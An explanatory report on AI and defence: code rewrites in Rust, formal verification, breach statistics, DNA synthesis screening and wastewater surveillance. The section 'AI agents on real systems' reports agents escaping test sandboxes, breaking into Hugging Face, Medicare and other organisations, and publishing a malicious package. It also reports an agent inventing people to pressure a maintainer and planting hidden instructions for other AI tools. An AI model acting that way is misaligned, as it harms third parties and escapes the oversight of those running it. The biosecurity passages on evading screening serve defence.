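Rewriting critical code used to be too expensive to consider. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the clearest evidence that this has changed. Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines in Zig, a language that, like C, requires programmers to manage memory themselves. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Anthropic model to move it to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. He thinks three engineers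 who knew the code would have needed a year.

Sumner first spent three hours working out with the model how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and had agents analyse which code was responsible for each piece of memory. Up to 64 copies of the model then translated the code file by file, keeping the original structure. Two other copies reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner merged the result once it passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they worked on both versions.

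The new version fixes 128 bugs. It also introduced 19 known regressions, mostly where similar-looking Zig and Rust code behaved differently, but all have since been fixed. In one case, a line that did useful work sat inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from finished programs. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but the rewrite is in real use. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained the unreleased Rust version.

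C programs may be harder to convert than Bun was. They often pass the address of some data without recording the data's size or which part of the program should free it, so a translator has to work this out from the rest of the code. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler can't check. A tool that marks everything this way will produce Rust quickly but keep most of C's dangers.

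DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) is funding tools that do better. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes one that translates with a language model and puts correctness and memory safety before elegance. Intel notes that there is no dependable conventional tool for translating arbitrary C programs into safe Rust. daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, says current AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with supervision. Bun was a hundred times larger, but few C projects have tests as thorough as Bun's.

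### Which flaws survive a rewrite

Some memory errors remain, because few large programs are rewritten entirely in safe Rust. About 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++. Bun also still includes large components written in those languages, such as JavaScriptCore, the engine that runs JavaScript in Apple's Safari browser. A flaw in these components could be as dangerous as it was before the rewrite.

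Rust turns other memory errors into crashes. Bun's rewrite carried over a bug that could write one place past the end of a list. It also lowered a limit, which caused real projects to trigger the bug. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it overwrite memory. A crash is far better than an intrusion, but it can still be serious in a power station.

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language does not remove logic errors. The new version can still accept a forged certificate, fail to require a password or show one customer another's records, without misusing memory. Java is memory-safe, yet the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge found flaws in Java programs beyond those the organizers had planted.

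In the earlier example of 1,000 possible points of entry, an intruder would still have a 95 per cent chance of finding a way in if a rewrite removed 70 per cent of them. Rewriting helps more than that figure suggests, because the memory errors it removes are often the ones that let an attacker take over a whole machine. But it works best when combined with repairing and verifying what remains.

### Proposals to do it at scale

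Bradley and Sastry want the US government to spend $100 million on a new research organisation that would rewrite 100 million lines of widely used open-source code in Rust before 2030. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, argues that the market won't pay for this because no single company is responsible for libraries that everyone uses. The budget allows $1 a line. The price no longer looks unrealistic, because at Bun's 31 cents a line the AI usage would cost about $31 million, leaving more than two-thirds of the budget for everything else.

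The other requirements are harder to meet. Bun had an expert owner who could decide alone to accept a million new lines. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for twenty years may not know Rust, and may not want to maintain AI-written code. If the maintainer refuses the new version, its backers have to maintain it themselves and persuade users to switch. The IEEE Spectrum article also mentions the shortage of Rust experts. When it was published, the $100 million had yet to be secured from government or private sources.

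Companies can act on their own code without this difficulty. van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement whose author hoped to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. Bun's rewrite slightly exceeded that rate for 11 days. The advertisement doesn't commit Microsoft to the goal, though, and the rate leaves people little time to read the new code.

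The largest public programme for verification is Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. When it began in 2024, it had the broader goal of having AI systems in areas such as power grids act only through a "gatekeeper" that could prove their actions safe. Success was meant to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way. ARIA set aside £18 million to develop AI models for the purpose.

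The agency dropped that part in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the required abilities. The agency put the money into tools for producing and checking proofs instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In her revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

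The programme has £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In September 2026 it opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A separate team will attack each component, which should reveal weak assumptions and faulty connections like those found in earlier studies. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way, so its main contribution is likely to be tools and examples for others to use. Charities and investors are funding similar work. According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, the Beneficial AI Foundation supports an effort to verify Signal's messaging software. The verification start-up &Truth has raised $70 million.

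### What could be covered

Code is a good candidate for proof if it is small, changes slowly, runs almost everywhere and has a purpose that someone can state exactly. Many AI-written proofs have been about encryption because it meets all four conditions. Compression is another good candidate. Lean's presentation describes an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. According to *Who Watches the Watchers*, ten agents built this version and its proof on their own.

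A program that didn't compress anything would satisfy the theorem, although it would fail zlib's ordinary tests. The theorem also covers only files that the library compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send a malformed one. Lean's own memory safety gives some protection against malformed files, but the proof of this theorem does not.

| Software | Prospects for proof | Prospects for a memory-safe rewrite |
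|---|---|---|
| Encryption libraries | Good; published standards supply most of the specification | Good |
| Small kernels and firewalls | Good, at higher cost | Good, with some unsafe code |
| Programs that read files and network messages | Good for memory errors; harder for full correctness | Very good, since attackers control the input |
| Browsers and large operating systems | Selected components only | Gradual; large parts would stay in C or C++ for years |
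| One company's business software | Poor; often nobody has written down what it should do | Little to gain where the language is already memory-safe |
| Old industrial and medical devices | Poor | Poor; owners could rarely install the result |

Cheap AI labour helps most with the upper rows of the table. It helps less with the last row, because even a perfect program would face the same delays as a patch. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann made a broader version of this point in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, before language models could write software. They argued that most techniques for building secure systems had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the obstacle was a multi-trillion-dollar collection of software built on insecure foundations. AI lowers the cost of replacing those foundations, but nobody has to switch. Peterson and colleagues expected that after a major attack, frightened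 organisations would spend more on familiar methods and avoid unfamiliar ones.

One recommendation is to grow secure systems alongside the old ones, as cities strengthen buildings against earthquakes when the owners renovate. A verified kernel makes this practical because it can run old, unverified software in an isolated compartment. An attacker who takes over a photo viewer, for example, can then reach only what the viewer has permission to use. A few thousand lines of proved code can limit the damage from millions of unproved lines, provided that people set the permissions sensibly. But if an accounting program has permission to make payments, a proof about the kernel won't prevent fraudulent payments by an attacker who takes over that program or steals the accountant's password.

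## Which ways into computer systems would remain?

Even if defenders repaired every important program and kept new flaws out, the accountant's stolen password would still work. Correct code accepts anyone who presents the right *credentials*, which are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that identify a user or a program.

Attackers can guess weak passwords, buy lists of stolen ones, or find credentials that a programmer has published by accident. They can also use *phishing*, in which they pose as someone the victim trusts and persuade the victim to reveal a password or approve a login. Voice phishing does this by phone.

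Some intruders have authorized access. An employee may sell access, or may have taken the job to get it, as North Korean IT workers have done at foreign companies under false identities. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant, found that these workers and spies typically went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with 14 days for intruders in general. An AI system that can do office work remotely might also get hired under a false identity.

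Wrong settings can let attackers into flawless software, for example when someone switches off a database's login during testing and forgets to switch it back on. A company with careful settings may still install a malicious update from a supplier. Attackers can also exploit flaws in hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, design faults in common processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Proofs like seL4's don't cover such faults.

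Better software also can't stop an attacker from renting computing power. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and what they are running. Lack of money is a partial obstacle for now. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that tried to get a phone number so it could open an email account. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for the number, and all failed, but it then found a free email provider that would let it register.

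### How breaches begin

Software flaws were the starting point for 31 per cent of recorded breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), up from 20 per cent the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). This was the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen credentials. Credential abuse accounted for 13 per cent (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*).

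Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports almost the same share for flaws, 32 per cent, in Mandiant's investigations. Mandiant's figures for cloud systems, which SecurityWeek reports separately, are very different.

| How the intruder got in | All investigations | Cloud systems |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Voice phishing | 11 per cent | 23 per cent |
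| Email phishing | 6 per cent | 15 per cent |

Another 17 per cent of the cloud intrusions came through a compromised third party, 16 per cent through stolen credentials and 14 per cent through insiders. This is probably partly because cloud companies maintain much of the software themselves and leave customers to manage accounts and permissions.

If attackers changed nothing else, then, perfect software would prevent about a third of breaches overall and about one in sixteen on cloud systems.

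### Why past breaches are a weak guide

Attackers would switch to other methods. Suppose an attacker first tries a software flaw, which works 60 per cent of the time. If that fails, it tries a stolen password, which works 40 per cent of the time, and then a deceptive phone call, which works 30 per cent of the time. It gets in 83 per cent of the time, and investigators trace 72 per cent of the break-ins to a flaw. If defenders eliminate every flaw, the attacker still gets in 58 per cent of the time. The repairs therefore prevent only 30 per cent of the break-ins, less than half the share that investigators traced to flaws.

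The shares also depend on who is attacking. SecurityWeek attributes voice phishing's lead on cloud systems largely to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Criminals like these have limited staff and may worry about arrest. Each phone call takes a person's time, whereas an AI system could make thousands at once. AI also makes new flaws easier to find, so it could raise or lower the share of breaches that begin with flaws.

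The figures also include few attacks run by AI. Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025, a period before the latest models, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on AI. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) doesn't treat 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures".

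Finally, these statistics record only how an intruder first got in. If an attacker uses a software flaw to reach one machine and stolen credentials to reach the next hundred, the breach is still counted under software flaws.

### AI agents on real systems

Four incidents in 2026 provide more direct evidence, because AI agents carried out the attacks. The incidents show what kinds of weakness a capable agent finds when it looks for them. In all four, the agents lacked some of the safeguards that developers put on public models. The agents were also trying to complete tasks that people had given them, so the incidents don't show how a system would behave if it were trying to escape human control.

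In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out by exploiting flaws in an internal service for installing software. They then got into Hugging Face using credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, together with previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. Once inside, they collected more credentials and spread, mostly looking for help with the test.

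Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring alerted the company to the incident. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI later got in touch to have credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

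Finding and fixing those flaws beforehand would have blocked the route the agents took, but might not have stopped them. OpenAI had rebuilt its software-installation service only days earlier, after agents overloaded it, and OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was finished. Tighter permissions would have been more dependable, because the agents went from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control of several clusters. Faster reactions at OpenAI would also have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

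OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and the models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

The models got in mainly through weak passwords, access points that required no login, and one common, well-known type of software flaw. One model also published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package ran on 15 systems, including a security company's malware scanner, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. The registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. In a separate case, the model worked out that its target was real and stopped. The victims' own defences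 did little to stop the intrusions, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Basic precautions would probably have prevented most of this, without any advanced search for flaws, but it is hard to get everyone to take them. One of the models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into. An attacker that doesn't care whom it attacks needs only one careless organisation, so it would still have plenty of targets if 99.9 per cent of organisations had good passwords.

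In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It exploited a server flaw that could be used without an account. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The damage was small because the portal was separate from Medicare's main systems and contained little worth protecting.

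Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agency that runs the portal did not detect the breach itself. It learned of it almost 12 weeks later, from an OpenAI email that sat unread for about a day and a half. This is the incident that earlier hardening would most clearly have prevented, either by fixing the flaw or by switching off a dated system. The minister responsible has since asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that the government will also retire other vulnerable systems sooner.

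In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, which it gave internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and someone else who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

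Repairing the project's code beforehand would not have helped, because the agent was trying to get a new weakness approved. A person stopped it by reading the proposed change carefully. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but says several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance. Relying on vigilance is worrying because many maintainers already have more AI-written reports than they can read. An AI reviewer could help them by flagging suspicious changes, though AISI's agent also planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other people's AI coding tools.

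### Defences that assume a break-in

Since defenders can't close every way in, they also need to limit what an intruder can do. *Least privilege* means giving each person and program only the access it needs. A machine that processes uploaded files, for example, doesn't need administrator credentials. Separating networks limits connections in the same way, so someone who breaks into a hospital's website can't reach its infusion pumps from there.

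Dividing a network to contain intruders can be more worthwhile than another round of patching. Suppose an intruder has an 80 per cent chance of getting into a hospital's network and can then reach everything on it. On average, 80 per cent of the systems are exposed. Repairs that halve the chance of entry reduce this to 40 per cent. Dividing the network into ten sealed parts of equal size reduces it to 8 per cent without any repairs, provided the intruder has only one way in. The benefit is smaller in practice because wards and laboratories have to exchange data, and an attacker who steals an administrator's credentials may be able to cross every division.

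*Phishing-resistant login* replaces the password with a secret stored on a phone or a small physical key. The device checks the website's address before it responds, so a fake site gets nothing it can use on the real one, even if the user is fooled. This kind of login doesn't protect against an employee who takes a bribe.

*Offline backups* are copies of data that an intruder can't reach over the network. They let an organisation recover after an attacker destroys or encrypts its data, but they can't undo a theft.

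AI should save the most effort on least privilege and separated networks, because much of that work is tedious analysis. In a large organisation, nobody knows which of many thousands of permissions people still use. An AI system could compare the permissions with the access logs and propose which to remove, then do the same for network connections. It would save less effort on login keys, which someone has to hand out, and on backups, which need storage and regular practice at restoring them. An AI system that manages permissions would need extensive access itself, so an organisation would have to trust it or restrict what it could change without approval.

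The best evidence that AI saves labour here comes from detecting and investigating intrusions. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack on its systems, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first were unusable because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked its requests. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, and advises other defenders to have one ready.

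That speed matters because intruders also move quickly. Security Point Break (2026) reports Mandiant's finding that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A defence that waits for someone to read an alert will usually be too late to keep the second group out.

Evidence that the four defences work comes mostly from individual cases. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring physical keys in early 2017. That is a strong result, but Google reported it about itself, and its employees have unusually good technical support. The Medicare portal shows the value of separation, and the spread through Hugging Face's clusters shows what can happen when one machine holds credentials for many others. The evidence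 for backups is indirect. Mandiant finds that ransomware gangs increasingly attack backup systems before demanding payment, which would be wasted effort if backups didn't help victims recover. These attacks are also a good reason to keep a copy offline.

AISI concludes that standard security practice remains the most effective response to agents like the ones it tested. Organisations have had that advice for years, but many have not followed it. Earlier audits by ANAO, Australia's national audit office, found low levels of cyber resilience across government bodies. AI can draft a list of excessive permissions overnight, but a manager still has to approve the changes and handle complaints from people who lose access they need.

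## Can dangerous pathogens be caught before they spread?

Unlike someone breaking into a computer, an attacker who wants to start an epidemic has to make something physical first, and suppliers can refuse to sell the genetic material for it. If that fails, health authorities can still look for the outbreak while few people are infected. The urgency of these defences depends partly on who could make a dangerous pathogen with AI's help, which researchers have begun to measure.

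### What AI adds to the threat

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, which took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received only safety training. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

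Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain that gap. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

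This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI may therefore have helped a fair amount or slightly hindered people, but it probably didn't make novices several times more successful.

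The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways, because they already had a laboratory and materials and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But they were beginners, and the models they used are now more than a year old. RAND and the biosecurity research group SecureBio later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found, according to Homeland Security Newswire, that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models may give better advice, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they would help the same people.

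Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the materials cost of making a common test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that people still had to keep the laboratory running. The article also describes a study from Stanford and the Arc Institute, published in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, but the study shows that AI can help design a complete virus.

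AI developers' own assessments are more informative about skilled attackers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates that threshold. A company's finding that a model is below a threshold depends on where the company sets it, and does not measure how many people would try to misuse the model or how far they would get.

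Some people seem to be trying to develop biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A trial of novices leaves out trained scientists like these.

Developers use filters to try to prevent such misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model. Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has looser restrictions. These filters protect only the models a company controls. They would not restrain a reckless developer's system, and users can often remove safeguards from open-weight models.

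None of this evidence measures what a misaligned AI could do if it directed the whole project itself. The AI would still need people or machines to do the laboratory work and would probably need to buy genetic material.

### How synthesis screening works

A biologist who needs a stretch of DNA usually types the sequence into a supplier's website and receives the molecule by post. As Gammack describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a careful supplier first uses software to compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA.

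The customer check matters because researchers often have good reasons to order parts of dangerous organisms. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need a gene from the virus its vaccine targets. The same order would be more suspicious if it came from a new customer with no scientific record and a residential address.

Many synthetic DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening procedure. Gammack, who runs a company in the field, calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, and a supplier that skips it may win orders that a careful one rejects.

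Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds pandemic prevention, has set targets for 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep genetic material cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

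Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that 90 per cent of those do it well. Then 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order, and a buyer who chose suppliers at random would, on average, raise two or three alarms before finding one that missed it. This puts biosecurity defenders in a much better position than software defenders. An intruder can try thousands of computers anonymously, but someone buying DNA has to provide a delivery address and payment details, so each alarm could lead to a visit from the police.

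The protection mostly disappears if the buyer knows which suppliers are careless. Sentinel Bio's remaining target is therefore "strategic ambiguity", where public information does not reveal where a bad order would get through. The protection also depends on somebody following up the alarms. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement, because a supplier that only refuses an order leaves the customer free to try elsewhere.

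Several of the gaps are organisational. Suppliers generally see only their own orders, so they don't know what a customer has bought elsewhere. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with benchtop synthesizers, without ordering from an outside company. Monrad and colleagues think it is necessary to secure these machines, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time. They are also starting a programme to protect other parts of the supply chain, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

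### Testing the software against AI designs

Comparing an order with known threats works less well if AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, working entirely on computers. The group included Microsoft researchers and people from the DNA industry. They used open-source AI to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran the sequences through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports.

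| | Result of screening |
|---|---|
| Before the update | Thousands of the variants passed undetected |
| After the update | The systems caught 97 per cent of the variants judged most dangerous and missed 3 per cent |

The rows describe different groups of sequences, so they can't be compared to measure the improvement. The 97 per cent reported by GlobalSpec covers the designs that seemed most likely to work like the original protein. It makes sense to measure these, because a design that has lost its harmful function is no threat even if the software misses it. But nobody made the proteins, and the computer predictions that they would still work may be wrong.

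The screening companies released their fixes before the study appeared, much as a software maintainer patches a flaw before its details are public. Hindustan Times points out that somebody also has to pay for regular updates, test them and make sure suppliers install them. A DNA supplier with old screening software can remain vulnerable to known flaws, as can a hospital with an old server.

The harder task is recognising a danger that nobody has catalogued. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which future synthetic proteins would be dangerous was a significant challenge. Screening software would have to judge what a sequence does instead of what it resembles. If AI can do that reliably, suppliers could rely less on lists of known dangers. But Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may already be capable enough to make many current screening procedures inadequate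 unless they are updated. They add that synthesis screening could become less dependable than they had hoped, in which case they would put less effort into it.

### What governments require

Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and private organisations began trying to prevent misuse of the technology. The US government later issued guidance. In April 2024 it told researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace those rules.

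The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for eight years or more. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will write the standards and test the screening systems by trying to get dangerous sequences past them. New benchtop synthesizers must run only jobs that a verified screening system has approved.

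Anyone who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to police their own purchasing. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives further objections from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. She also notes that people can modify DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls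 the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do quickly and may not get the money.

NIST's hardest job may be defining a dangerous sequence. In October, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers would soon be responsible for catching sequences whose function makes them dangerous, without the guidance officials had promised. The November policy directs NIST to maintain a list of such sequences and a method for identifying them. Until NIST does so, two careful suppliers could reach opposite decisions about the same order.

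Only Congress can easily extend the rules to everyone. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis suppliers screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of such a law, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The companies' support makes commercial sense, because a law would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

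Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025 as part of a wider Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to take effect. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep their American customers. That should work on large exporters but would do little about suppliers that sell only in their home markets.

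### From a sample to an alert

If an attacker gets past these controls, or never needs to order DNA, the next chance to detect the pathogen comes once people are infected. Doctors may not notice anything unusual, especially if the early symptoms resemble flu. An ordinary laboratory test will not help either, because it detects only the pathogen it was designed for.

*Metagenomic sequencing* avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. A city could use it on its sewage in the following way:

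1. Staff at a treatment plant collect wastewater, which contains traces from everyone connected to the sewers.
2. A laboratory filters the sample, extracts the genetic material and copies any RNA into DNA, which most sequencing machines need.
3. The machine reads a huge number of short fragments, called reads.
4. Software matches each read with known organisms. Most come from bacteria, and only a tiny fraction from viruses that infect people.
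5. The software flags reads from known dangerous pathogens, reads that seem to join a familiar virus to something that doesn't belong there, and unfamiliar sequences that become more common each week.
6. An analyst checks the result. If it looks real, a laboratory designs a specific test for the suspect, and doctors use it to look for patients.

The last kind of flag needs no prior knowledge of the pathogen. In *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed recording how common every genetic sequence normally is at sites around the world, then looking for changes from that baseline. Even a virus with an engineered sequence has to spread to cause an epidemic, and its genetic material will usually become more common as it does. Ordinary winter viruses also become more common as they spread, so someone still has to work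 out which increases are harmless.

AI could help most with reads that match nothing in the databases. Standard software compares the letters of two sequences. A model trained on many natural proteins may recognise that an unfamiliar sequence probably codes for part of a virus, even if few of the letters match. DNA suppliers face a similar but easier problem, because they see the whole order, while a sequencing machine produces short fragments. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. That could be useful in a remote clinic if independent tests confirm it.

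Such a model has to be extremely accurate. If it examines a billion reads a week and wrongly flags one in a million, it will produce 1,000 false alarms a week. Requiring many reads from the same suspicious genome eliminates most of these false alarms, but the virus keeps spreading while those reads are collected.

### How many people are infected by then?

The delay depends on how much of the sample comes from the virus. Researchers at the Observatory measure this with a quantity called RA(1%), which *predicting virus relative abundance in wastewater* defines as the fraction of reads that match a virus when 1 per cent of people have caught it in the past week. If the system raises an alert after a fixed number of matching reads, then roughly

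percentage of people infected at the alert = reads needed for an alert ÷ (reads per week × RA(1%))

Suppose that RA(1%) is one in ten million and an alert needs 100 matching reads. At a billion reads a week, the virus produces about 100 matching reads for every 1 per cent of the population infected, so the alert comes when 1 per cent have caught it, or 10,000 people in a city of a million.

| Reads per week | Infections at the alert, if RA(1%) is 1 in 10 million | Infections at the alert, if the virus is four times scarcer |
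|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 400 |

The right-hand column is realistic, since the Observatory's researchers estimate that flu is about a quarter as common in wastewater as the virus that causes Covid, at the same rate of infection. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues made such estimates by combining sequencing data from four wastewater studies with public-health figures for 11 human viruses. SecureBio announced the study's journal publication in *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*. Nobody can know the figure for a new virus in advance, and a virus that people shed mostly by coughing might barely show up in sewage.

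The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) uses a slightly fuller model, in which the virus's share of the reads depends on how many people are infected at the time. Leaving aside adjustments for the timing of samples, the sequencing required is

reads per day = (*r* + *β*) × *K* ÷ (*b* × *c*)

Here *r* is the outbreak's daily growth rate, *β* is the daily rate at which people recover, *K* is the number of matching reads needed and *c* is the share of people who have ever been infected by the time of the alert. The factor *b* converts the share of people currently infected into a share of reads. Detecting a faster outbreak at the same stage takes more sequencing, because more of the people infected so far caught the virus recently and have had little time to shed it. If infections last a week on average, detecting an outbreak that doubles every three days takes about 55 per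 cent more reads than detecting one that doubles every week.

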